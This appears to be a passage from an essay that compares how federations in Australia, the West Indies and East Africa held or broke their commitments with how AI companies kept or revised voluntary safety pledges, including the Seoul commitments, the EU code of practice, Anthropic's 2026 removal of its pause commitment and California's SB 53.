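In February 1890 politicians from the Australian colonies met in Melbourne and agreed unanimously on "an early union under the Crown". A convention in Sydney drafted a constitution the following year, but left each colony's parliament to decide what to do with it. Henry Parkes, the premier of New South Wales and leader of the federation movement, lost office that October. Its parliament put the draft aside, and the other colonies waited for New South Wales to act. The draft lapsed without any colony renouncing the principle or formally rejecting the terms.

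In 1893 supporters of federation met at Corowa, a town on the border between New South Wales and Victoria. John Quick, a lawyer, persuaded them to stop asking parliaments to approve a text and to seek approval for a procedure instead. Each colony would pass a law under which voters elected delegates to a new convention, and would then hold a referendum on whatever constitution the convention produced. The premiers adopted the main features of the plan in 1895.

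The Corowa plan made delay harder, because each colony that passed the law committed itself to a sequence of steps before it knew the terms. But each colony's voters decided only for their own colony, whereas Locke's rule would have let a majority of colonies outvote the rest.

In June 1898 voters in New South Wales approved the proposed constitution by 71,595 to 66,228, but the colony's parliament had required at least 80,000 votes in favour, so the proposal failed. Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania all approved it. Those three could have federated by themselves, but a federation without the most populous colony had little appeal.

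George Reid, the premier of New South Wales, then asked for changes. Early in 1899 the other premiers agreed to put the capital in New South Wales, though at least 100 miles from Sydney. They also made deadlocks between the two houses of parliament easier to resolve, and put a ten-year limit on a rule that returned most customs revenue to the states. In June the colony's voters approved the revised text by 107,420 to 82,741.

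Reid had praised federation while listing the draft's faults, and his critics called him "Yes-No Reid". The nickname was unfair to him as a negotiator, because he named terms he would accept, the other premiers granted most of them, and his colony joined. The premiers had no authority under the Corowa plan to rewrite the convention's work, but they made up for this by sending the new text back to the voters.

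Western Australia joined last, after winning the right to tax goods from the other states for five years, at rates that fell each year. By the 1930s its farmers and miners were selling their produce at low world prices but paying high prices for machinery, because federal tariffs protected factories in the east. In April 1933 the state's voters chose to leave by 138,653 to 70,706. They also rejected a convention to revise the constitution, and on the same day voted out the state government that had campaigned for secession.

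The preamble to the Australian constitution calls the federation "indissoluble", and the text contains no procedure for leaving. But the constitution was part of a British law, so Western Australia asked the British Parliament to release it from the federation. In 1935 a parliamentary committee in London decided that Parliament should not receive the petition, because by convention it legislated on such Australian matters only when the Australian government asked. That government made no such request, but it set up a commission to recommend grants for the poorer states, which eased Western Australia's complaint. The state stayed in the federation without any use of force.

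### The West Indies

In September 1947, delegates from Britain's Caribbean colonies met in Montego Bay, Jamaica. In their first resolution, they accepted "the principle of a federation" in which each colony would keep control of everything it had not specifically handed over. They then appointed a committee to work out what federation would involve.

F. J. Seaford, who had represented British Guiana, thought the delegates should have seen the terms of federation before agreeing to it in principle. He told his colony's legislature that the appointment of the committee showed the other delegates "had not the least idea of what they were asking for in principle", according to the Parliament of Guyana's *Parliamentary Debates 10th March 1948*. People at home wanted to know what joining would cost them and whether prices would rise. He asked the legislature to accept the other thirteen resolutions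 but reserve judgement on federation until it had seen the committee's report. British Guiana never joined, and because its delegates had refused to endorse the principle, they could not be accused of going back on it.

Seaford also suspected that the other delegates mainly wanted self-government and saw federation as a quick way to get it. Country Studies' *The West Indies Federation, 1957-62* partly supports this, reporting that at Montego Bay the British were interested in efficient administration while the West Indians talked about independence. When members endorse a principle as a way to reach another goal, their support depends on the principle continuing to serve that goal.

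The members negotiated the terms for more than ten years and still left some of the hardest ones unsettled. A conference in 1956 called a customs union "highly desirable in principle" and referred it to a commission (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 February 1956 vol 549 cc1182-4*). The federation began in January 1958 with ten members. Jamaica had over half the population but only 17 of the 45 seats in the elected house. The federal government could not tax incomes for its first five years, and its prime minister, Grantley Adams, alarmed Jamaicans by suggesting that it might later do so retrospectively. Jamaica worried that a customs union would expose its new factories to competition, while Trinidad worried about migrants from poorer islands. According to *The Federation persuasion* (Parker, 2025), the structure favoured the smaller, poorer islands.

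Alexander Bustamante, one of Jamaica's most popular politicians, seconded the motion to put the Montego Bay resolutions to the vote, but by 1960 he was leading the campaign to leave the federation. Norman Manley, the premier, supported federation and promised a referendum on whether to stay. He then won Jamaica nearly half the seats in a reformed federal house and a way to block federal control of income tax and industrial development.

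Despite the concessions, Jamaicans voted to leave the federation on 19 September 1961, by 256,261 to 217,319, according to the official figures in Ghany's *Federation and Independence*. The Gleaner's *It's Jamaica Alone* (1961) reported a majority of 35,535 from the first count, about 3,400 below the official one. Only four parishes, including Kingston, voted to stay. Turnout was 61.5%, so the votes of about a third of registered voters were enough for Jamaica to leave.

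Bustamante's switch contradicted what he had endorsed at Montego Bay in 1947, but it did him no visible harm, and his party won the next election. Jamaican voters who disliked the terms had no reason to punish him for agreeing with them, and the people with most reason to resent the switch lived on other islands and could not vote against him.

Eric Williams, Trinidad's premier, remarked that "one from ten leaves nought", and took his own island out. Britain dissolved the federation in May 1962.

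| Vote | For union | Against | Share for union | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, 1898 | 71,595 | 66,228 | 51.9% | Missed the minimum; terms changed |
| New South Wales, 1899 | 107,420 | 82,741 | 56.5% | Joined |
| Western Australia, 1933 | 70,706 | 138,653 | 33.8% | Stayed |
| Jamaica, 1961 | 217,319 | 256,261 | 45.9% | Left |

Western Australians voted to leave the Australian federation by a far larger margin than Jamaicans voted to leave the West Indian one, but only Jamaica left. The British Parliament had the legal power to release both. It would not override an independent Australian government, but the West Indian federation was still a colony, and Britain was willing to let Jamaica go. Jamaica became independent less than a year after the vote. In terms of the exit model, it probably gained more than it lost by leaving, since leaving brought it something it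 had wanted all along.

### East Africa

On 5 June 1963 Jomo Kenyatta of Kenya, Julius Nyerere of Tanganyika and Milton Obote of Uganda met in Nairobi and pledged to federate, aiming to do so by the end of the year. They declared that "there is no more room for slogans and words", in a text that the East African Community quotes in *Towards Political Federation in the East African Community*. A working party of ministers began to draft the terms.

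*Freedom and Unity*, a history drawing on British and American diplomatic files, describes how quickly the ministers fell out. Obote wanted each country to keep its own seat at the United Nations. Uganda also disagreed with the others about citizenship, foreign borrowing and the president's powers. Kenyatta was the likely president, Nyerere the likely prime minister or vice-president, and Tom Mboya of Kenya wanted to be foreign minister, which left Obote fourth. The capital would probably be Nairobi, and Nyerere insisted on Swahili as the official language, although it had never become a common language in Uganda.

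Obote also had trouble at home because he governed with the support of a party loyal to the king of Buganda, Uganda's largest kingdom, which had long opposed federation. A British adviser warned that Uganda would have to amend about twenty sections of its constitution, and that a few of these amendments needed a two-thirds vote in Buganda's parliament.

Politicians who all praised federation meant incompatible things by it. Kenya's governing party hoped it would end the regional governments that limited the party's power. Ronald Ngala, the opposition leader, asked for Kenya's Coast Region to join as a separate member, on equal terms with Uganda and Tanganyika. A prominent politician in Buganda suggested the same for that kingdom. These politicians did not agree on which territories would federate, so they had no shared concept, in Dworkin's sense, to interpret.

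Obote disputed what the principle required without renouncing it. He said in October that he would not neglect workers and farmers for "a false image of Pan-Africanism: the farmer cannot eat it!" His critics had no way to change his position, and the year ended without a federation.

In 1964 members of Kenya's governing party used the pledge to press Kenyatta for federation, in which he too had lost interest. When he called them disloyal, they answered that they were only repeating what the leaders had promised in June 1963, and one complained that Kenyatta was "treating us like schoolboys". In June 1964 they defeated the government in parliament by passing a motion for federation by 15 August. Kenyatta then suggested in a speech that the declaration's only real purpose had been to speed up Kenya's independence. Nyerere's government replied that its own commitment had been genuine.

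The conditions for entrapment were nearly ideal, since the promise was clear and recent and the audience was willing to quote it, but the only effect was to embarrass Kenyatta. American diplomats thought that some of the members were using federation to express a wider dissatisfaction with his authoritarianism, which nobody dared to raise openly. If so, their victory is weaker evidence of support for federation than it appears. Kenyatta may also have changed his account of his motives afterwards, but the declaration certainly helped to bring about independence. Within days of it, Britain promised a conference to settle Kenya's independence, and Kenya became independent that December.

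Nyerere had seen the danger in 1960, when he offered to delay Tanganyika's independence so that the countries could federate first. Once each had its own flag and government, he said, persuading them would be "a million times more difficult". In October 1963 he told the American ambassador that the June declaration had been a mistake because it had created resentments. *Freedom and Unity* argues that politicians worked out their national interests while negotiating, which would mean that the talks produced some of the dissent as well as revealing it.

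All three leaders have died, but the principle remains in the 1999 treaty that founded the present East African Community. The treaty commits its members to "ultimately, a Political Federation" but sets no date.

### Franck's explanation

The legal scholar Thomas Franck edited *Why Federations Fail* (1968), which studies the West Indies, East Africa, Central Africa and Malaysia. He argues that a federation needs leaders who are committed to union as an end in itself. A common language or the prospect of economic gain helps, but is not enough to hold members together. Members that unite to gain independence sooner may separate once they have it. In East Africa, Franck blamed a few politicians for "personal ambitions and ego triumphant over the logic of history".

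The thesis fits several of the facts. Bustamante and Kenyatta both endorsed union while it promised to lead to independence, and both dropped it when they could get independence without it. But Birmingham (1968), in *Book Review. Why Federations Fail*, said the thesis may be tautological. If the only evidence that leaders lacked commitment is that their federation failed, then their lack of commitment doesn't explain the failure.

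We can avoid circularity in Franck's thesis by measuring leaders' commitment by what they gave up for union before they knew how it would end. Nyerere offered to postpone his country's independence, which was a real sacrifice. When the West Indies held their first federal election in 1958, Manley and Williams, the federation's best-known supporters, stayed in their own islands' governments and left the federal leadership to others. By this measure, Franck's thesis fits the West Indies fairly well.

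Franck's explanation is weaker for the federations that survived, which his book did not cover. Most of New York's delegates disliked the Constitution even as they ratified it. Reid bargained over customs revenue and the site of the capital. Franck complained that Jamaican politicians had discussed federation "in narrow terms of economic self-interest", but so had politicians in New South Wales, where voters approved federation. Commitment to union for its own sake seems to matter in the people who push for it, such as Hamilton and Parkes, while reluctant members only need to find joining better than staying out.

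Birmingham preferred an economic explanation and thought Jamaicans had voted on the questions that mattered most. As in the three-firm example, a gain for the group could be a loss for one member. Kenya, the region's industrial centre, had gained from the common market at its neighbours' expense, and Tanganyika had probably lost. Yet Tanganyika wanted federation most, and Uganda objected. Nyerere may have reasoned that only a shared government would redistribute the gains. A member that loses under existing arrangements may therefore want either to leave them or to deepen them.

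Parker mainly blames ethnic and local loyalties. He notes that Trinidad's Indian minority feared being overwhelmed by the region's Black majority, and Buganda's resistance also fits his argument. But each island had its own economy as well as its own identity, so it is hard to tell which influenced its voters.

### Threats, procedures and the cost of staying out

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that politicians accept a federal bargain when they face a military or diplomatic threat, or see a chance to expand. In 1787, British troops occupied forts on the American side of the border. Australians had worried since the 1880s about German and French expansion in the Pacific. The West Indies had no comparable enemy, and Britain still handled their defence.

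East Africa fits this pattern less well. Soldiers mutinied in Tanganyika, Uganda and Kenya in January 1964, and the danger revived talk of federation, but Obote's government in Uganda kept the same objections. Tanganyika and Zanzibar did unite that April, a few months after a revolution in Zanzibar, so a threat can evidently hurry leaders who are already willing to unite.

Procedure explains more of the difference. The Americans dropped the rule that all thirteen states had to agree, so a reluctant state could no longer block the others and had to choose between joining and being left out. The Australians fixed the steps in advance and let voters decide. In East Africa, three leaders had to agree on everything, with no rule for what would happen if they did not. In the West Indies, the governments kept renegotiating the terms after the federation had started, so every member could hope to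 get better terms by threatening to leave.

A federation needed both a fair procedure and serious disadvantages for members that stayed out. Manley's referendum in Jamaica was as fair as any in Australia, but it ended the federation. North Carolina waited until November 1789 to join the United States, after Congress had proposed the amendments. Rhode Island, which had refused to attend the Philadelphia convention, held out until May 1790. It ratified by two votes, less than two weeks after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Jamaica faced no such pressure, and Uganda lost nothing immediately by refusing, because the common market carried on without a federation.

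Endorsing the principle was not enough by itself to keep a dissenting member in any of the four federations. Delaware and New South Wales stayed because the other members changed the terms. New York ratified because the union was going ahead without it. Western Australia remained because nobody with the power to release it would do so.

### How far the comparison with firms goes

Four cases are too few to show how often federations hold together, and these four are not a fair sample. Historians know the American and Australian debates in such detail partly because those federations lasted. Parker counts about a dozen unions proposed or attempted after 1945, almost none of which survived ten years in their original form. Dissent can also be undercounted when participants leave before a federation forms. New Zealand sent delegates to the Australian meetings of 1890 and 1891 but never joined,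 so counting only the six founding states makes the agreement look firmer than it was.

States also differ from firms in ways that mostly make states easier to hold to an agreement. A firm can shift its work to another country, sell a division or merge with a competitor, but a state cannot move. New York lay between New England and the rest of the union, and would have had federal customs posts on both sides if it had stayed out. Federal governments also have armies, and the United States used its army against states that seceded. Members of an industry pledge have no such force unless a government enforces the pledge for them.

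Elections can also help bind people who objected. When New South Wales voted to join, the 82,741 people who had voted no became citizens of the new federation too, and most accepted that they had lost a fair vote. A firm's employees and customers rarely vote on a pledge, and a new chief executive may not feel obliged to keep a predecessor's promise. But elections can also break a union, as they did in Jamaica, and a firm's board faces no rival party campaigning to leave.

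The delegates in Philadelphia discussed a related weakness on the day they endorsed a national government. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania described a federal union, in the usage of the time, as "a mere compact resting on the good faith of the parties". George Mason of Virginia added that nobody could really punish a whole state, so the new government had to act directly on individuals. An industry pledge is a compact in Morris's sense. Its members could still follow the American example and agree that the terms take effect once a certain number of firms accept them, so that no single firm has a veto. But New York had to fear being left out of the union, whereas a firm that stays out of a costly pledge may win customers from those that joined.

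## AI companies and the terms of their shared commitments, 2023 to mid-2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House they would make their products safe before release, protect their systems and earn the public's trust. Their promise was a compact in Gouverneur Morris's sense, because it rested only on the parties' good faith. Over the next three years, companies and governments set more detailed terms for the same broad aim in a text signed in Seoul, a European code and a California law.

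### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to accept a set of eight commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, labelling AI-generated content and guarding model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

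The original seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company well behind OpenAI could have kept them without doing anything. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed what the sixteen companies had done by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met.

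The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. This category had three indicators per company, so the researchers found adequate evidence in about 8 of 48 cases.

A company that received a zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights carefully but not publish how, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they had little to guard. Others may have given a government information that they were not free to release.

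High scores also don't show that the pledge changed anything. The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, and they might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies report, about six months after making such commitments, what they had done about each one. Such reports would help show whether the companies had changed their conduct. The White House had set up no way to check compliance, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had lost interest in its commitments or was keeping them privately.

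### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the leading American developers as well as Mistral from France, Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. Three of its duties matter most here:

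- Each company would set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards.
- It would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.
- In the extreme case, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

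Each company chooses the thresholds that trigger the third duty, although the duty looks like a firm rule. Companies are asked to seek input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but the text gives nobody the power to reject a threshold. In Aquinas's terms, every signatory makes its own *determinatio*. Under this arrangement, the three firms that could not agree on a compute cap, a waiting period or an auditor's veto would not have had to agree, because each could have picked the terms that suited it. But a company that later finds its own threshold too expensive can try to change it.

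The text allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" because the science is changing, but a company that changes its approach must tell the public why.

### Who published a framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check than the White House ones in one respect, because they require signatories to publish a framework. A signatory that hasn't published one has broken that part of its promise, even if it is careful in private.

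Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver had frameworks before 2025. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, around the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists these documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version marked xAI's framework as a draft and put Nvidia among the companies without one. By December 2025 Nvidia had also published one, bringing the total to twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

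METR also recorded which frameworks contain conditions for halting development and which contain conditions for halting deployment. The Seoul text calls for both.

| What the signatory had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
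| Conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| A framework with neither | Cohere |
| A related document, but no full framework | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The last two rows come from a later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Only six of the twenty signatories had therefore written down both parts of their promise, not to develop and not to deploy a model they couldn't make safe enough.

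A week after the Paris summit, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced in a press release that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. The ten included Meta, even though it had published a framework. The group thought the risk thresholds were vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft.

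*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the twelve published documents. Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had complied. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score only 54%, three times the median, which implies a median of about 18%.

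Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gave both companies a bad grade for not complying but still listed them as signatories. Neither had needed to withdraw, because the Seoul text contains no procedure for removing a member that ignores it.

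### Europe's code of practice

The European Union gave companies a clearer occasion to dissent. Its AI Act has placed binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers companies one way to show that they meet those duties. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter covers much of the same ground as the Seoul text in far more detail. Companies agreed in Seoul to set thresholds, and the code requires them to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached yet. They agreed in Seoul only to "work toward information sharing", while the code requires them to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks until it is resolved, and file a final report within 60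 days after that.

Future of Life Institute tracked the responses of nine companies:

| Company | Signed in Seoul | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Yes | Signed |
| Mistral | Yes | Signed |
| xAI | Yes | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Yes | Declined |
| Z.ai | Yes | No public position |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No public position |

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He said that Europe was on the wrong path on AI, and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the code's safety and security chapter, but it called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm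 innovation.

xAI's position is fairly consistent with what it endorsed in Seoul. It accepted the chapter that deals with severe risks and rejected rules on copyright, which it had never endorsed there. Meta's position is harder to square with its signature. Later that month xAI signed the safety chapter alone, which suggests that Meta could have done the same, so an objection to the rest of the code doesn't explain why Meta refused that chapter too.

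Yet there is little sign that anybody used Meta's Seoul signature against it. The public argument was about whether the code went further than the AI Act. Critics who cited the signature would have had a weak case, because Meta had published its own framework with thresholds, as the Seoul text asked. The text's closest equivalent to a duty to accept the code is a promise to "take into account" emerging best practice and international standards, and a company can do that and still reject a standard. Entrapment works only if the principle clearly applies to the case, and the Seoul principle let every company say that its own framework was enough.

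Meta may have objected to owing these duties to a regulator more than to the duties themselves. The code requires a company to describe how it intends its model to behave, including which requests the model should refuse. Meta has since promised to publish a similar description of each of its most advanced models, though it hadn't done so by June 2026. It made that promise in the second version of its own framework, which it can rewrite.

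Meta refused the code, but it still has to comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. The same applies to xAI for the two chapters it rejected. Leaving a purely voluntary pledge would have ended both companies' obligations under it.

Signing detailed terms also doesn't prove much by itself. Mistral accepted the whole code and still has no public framework, although it may have given regulators documents that outsiders can't see. xAI accepted the safety chapter, but the experts who graded the company for the Future of Life Institute called its risk thresholds "effectively non-binding" and found no procedure connecting them to decisions about releasing a model.

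### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's case is more awkward, because the company objected to terms it had written itself. In September 2023 it published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place.

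In its original policy, Anthropic also committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy as a public promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe until the company had measures that kept the risks acceptable.

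Under that version, if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once, it would look for a temporary measure that was just as safe. If it couldn't find one, it would take the model out of use or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with a two-part policy. The first part sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. The second makes recommendations for the whole industry, which now include security strong enough to resist theft by the most capable governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of these recommendations, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

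In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its reasons for going ahead despite the risks it finds. It also promised a public list of safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments".

The company didn't rule out delay entirely. Both versions make some allowance for competitors, but they start from opposite ends.

| Situation when Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
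|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A rival is about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, at serious risk to the world | May lower its own safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | No duty to delay, but must justify going ahead in a Risk Report |
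| Rivals are close and their safeguards are unknown | Pause | No duty to delay |

The duties to delay in the right-hand column apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The last row probably matters most, because Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and the new policy allows it to continue in that case.

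### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. Its tests were much less conclusive than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Governments had moved slowly, and politics had turned towards competition and growth. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that the highest level of security for model weights is not yet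 achievable and will probably need help from the national security agencies.

It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels of protection to be easy to reach, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

These reasons help explain the decision, but they are weaker as excuses. A rival's progress is usually a poor excuse for breaking a promise, and Anthropic plainly foresaw competition, since its 2023 policy had an exception for an emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The trouble with the tests is a better excuse, because nobody could have known in 2023 how inconclusive they would be. But uncertain tests are a reason to redraw the thresholds or allow a wider margin for error, and they don't show that a company should continue once it believes a model is too dangerous.

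Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and less careful companies went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the commitment before having to pause under it. Critics therefore can't cite the change as a case of Anthropic releasing a dangerous model in breach of the old policy, though the company acted on a forecast of what its rivals would do.

### Was it a broken promise?

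In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the commitment and that breaking it would make later agreements harder, both among AI companies and between companies and governments.

Much of this evidence concerns what Anthropic's staff said about the policy, since they sometimes went further than its text. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence about pausing. Oliver Habryka, another critic, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines were and hadn't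 claimed that they would never move.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence based on the policy's text. The policy always allowed for revision, and under the May 2025 version the board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee the company. The exception for competitors was also public, in a footnote, so it limited the assurance Anthropic had given others.

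But the condition in the footnote was fairly narrow. It applied when another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that endangered the world. The 2023 version was narrower still. Neither version gave readers much reason to expect the company to stop promising to pause when it merely had close rivals. A right to revise the policy's details is also weaker than a right to remove its purpose. Staff who told outsiders that the company was bound encouraged them to ignore both the condition and the right to revise.

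The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is therefore fair when it comes from people who relied on those assurances, for example in taking a job at the company or defending it to others. The charge is weaker for anyone who had read the footnote. The company owed them at least notice and an explanation. It explained the change fully and gave notice before any pause was due, though the new policy took effect on the day it appeared.

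Mowshowitz gives the company credit for this and would rather a company back away from a commitment openly than break it quietly. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that it should still answer for having made the promise. These two judgments are compatible, since a person who promises two friends the same spare ticket has to let one of them down and still owes that friend something.

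The revision also shows that people may feel little obligation to keep a promise they didn't make. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

### GovAI's more favourable view

Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defend the change with more reservations in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was negative. They worried that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so in breach of an explicit promise would have caused an outcry. There would be much less of one if Anthropic published a Risk Report that found the danger too high but justified going ahead anyway.

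They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which it thought would leave it behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the footnote later, but that would have given it a reason to play down how much its own models added to the danger. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency. They also report that tying a threshold to an expensive pause, as the old policy did, discourages a company from admitting that a model has crossed it.

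The comparison is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, and most of the argument depends on that assumption. Williams and Freund say they already thought a pause unlikely. But if there was even a modest chance that the commitment would have made the company stop, or spend more on safeguards to avoid stopping, then removing it gave up a real benefit. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better defences against the misuse of its models for biological weapons, which suggests that the policy had this kind of effect.

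The replacement also depends heavily on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Outside review was required only for a highly capable model whose report the company had heavily redacted. In April 2026 Anthropic partly addressed this criticism by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, but it did not restore the pause.

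Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Anthropic's revision can't have caused all of this, because ten months before it, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Once several companies have such clauses, each can cite the others to justify weakening its own requirements, much like firms that promise to slow down only if everyone else does.

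### Does the new policy still meet the Seoul commitments?

Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that the document helped satisfy both the White House and the Seoul commitments. The introduction to the February 2026 version has no such statement.

The new policy passes the easier parts of the test. It is a published framework that specifies which dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards and requires more public reporting than the Seoul text does.

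Anthropic's new policy is much harder to reconcile with the duty not to develop or deploy. The Seoul text requires a process under which a company goes ahead "only if" it judges that the remaining risks would stay below its thresholds. Under the new policy, Anthropic may go ahead when the risks are high in absolute terms, if it concludes that the benefits justify them or that its own models add little to the danger its rivals already create. The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report in that case, which is a real check, but under the Seoul text a company should not decide to go ahead at that level of risk.

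Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by any relevant risk factor, so the company might count only the risk its model adds to what already exists when defining an intolerable risk. This is a strained reading, because the text refers to the severe risks "posed by a model or system" and doesn't mention subtracting the risks posed by others. If every company subtracted those risks, they could all release models that none would have been allowed to release alone.

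Anthropic has a much better answer in the clause about evolving approaches, which covers the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so, read literally, the clause lets a signatory revise even that promise as long as it publishes its reasons. Anthropic published several pages of them. A critic can object that the clause only lets companies find new ways to manage risks, and that managing them effectively remains the stated outcome. No court, committee or secretariat exists to decide between these readings.

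The revision departs from the clearest promise in the Seoul text, but another sentence in that text probably allows it. An AI company that signed in Seoul can soften its own criteria, whereas the banks had to persuade Race to Zero to soften its criteria before they could stay on easier terms.

### What California's law adds

California turned part of this arrangement into law with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The statute, as quoted by METR, requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

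California's law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its framework risked only criticism. The California law also forbids a company to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. It applies to every developer above its size threshold within the state's jurisdiction, including any that never signed a pledge or has since renounced one.

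A company may still weaken its framework. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, including the thresholds the company uses, but it doesn't set those thresholds or require the company to promise a pause. The company must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul rule is similar in that it lets companies change their approach if they explain why, but the law also requires a company to follow the old version until it adopts the new one.

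Anthropic's revision also raises the question of which document the law applies to. The company keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and according to a footnote in the February 2026 policy, it addresses laws such as SB 53 in documents of that kind. The pause was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so if only the compliance framework counts, California's rules on changing a framework may not have applied to the pause's removal. But the attorney general could argue that any written protocol for managing catastrophic risks is a framework under the law, whatever the company calls it.

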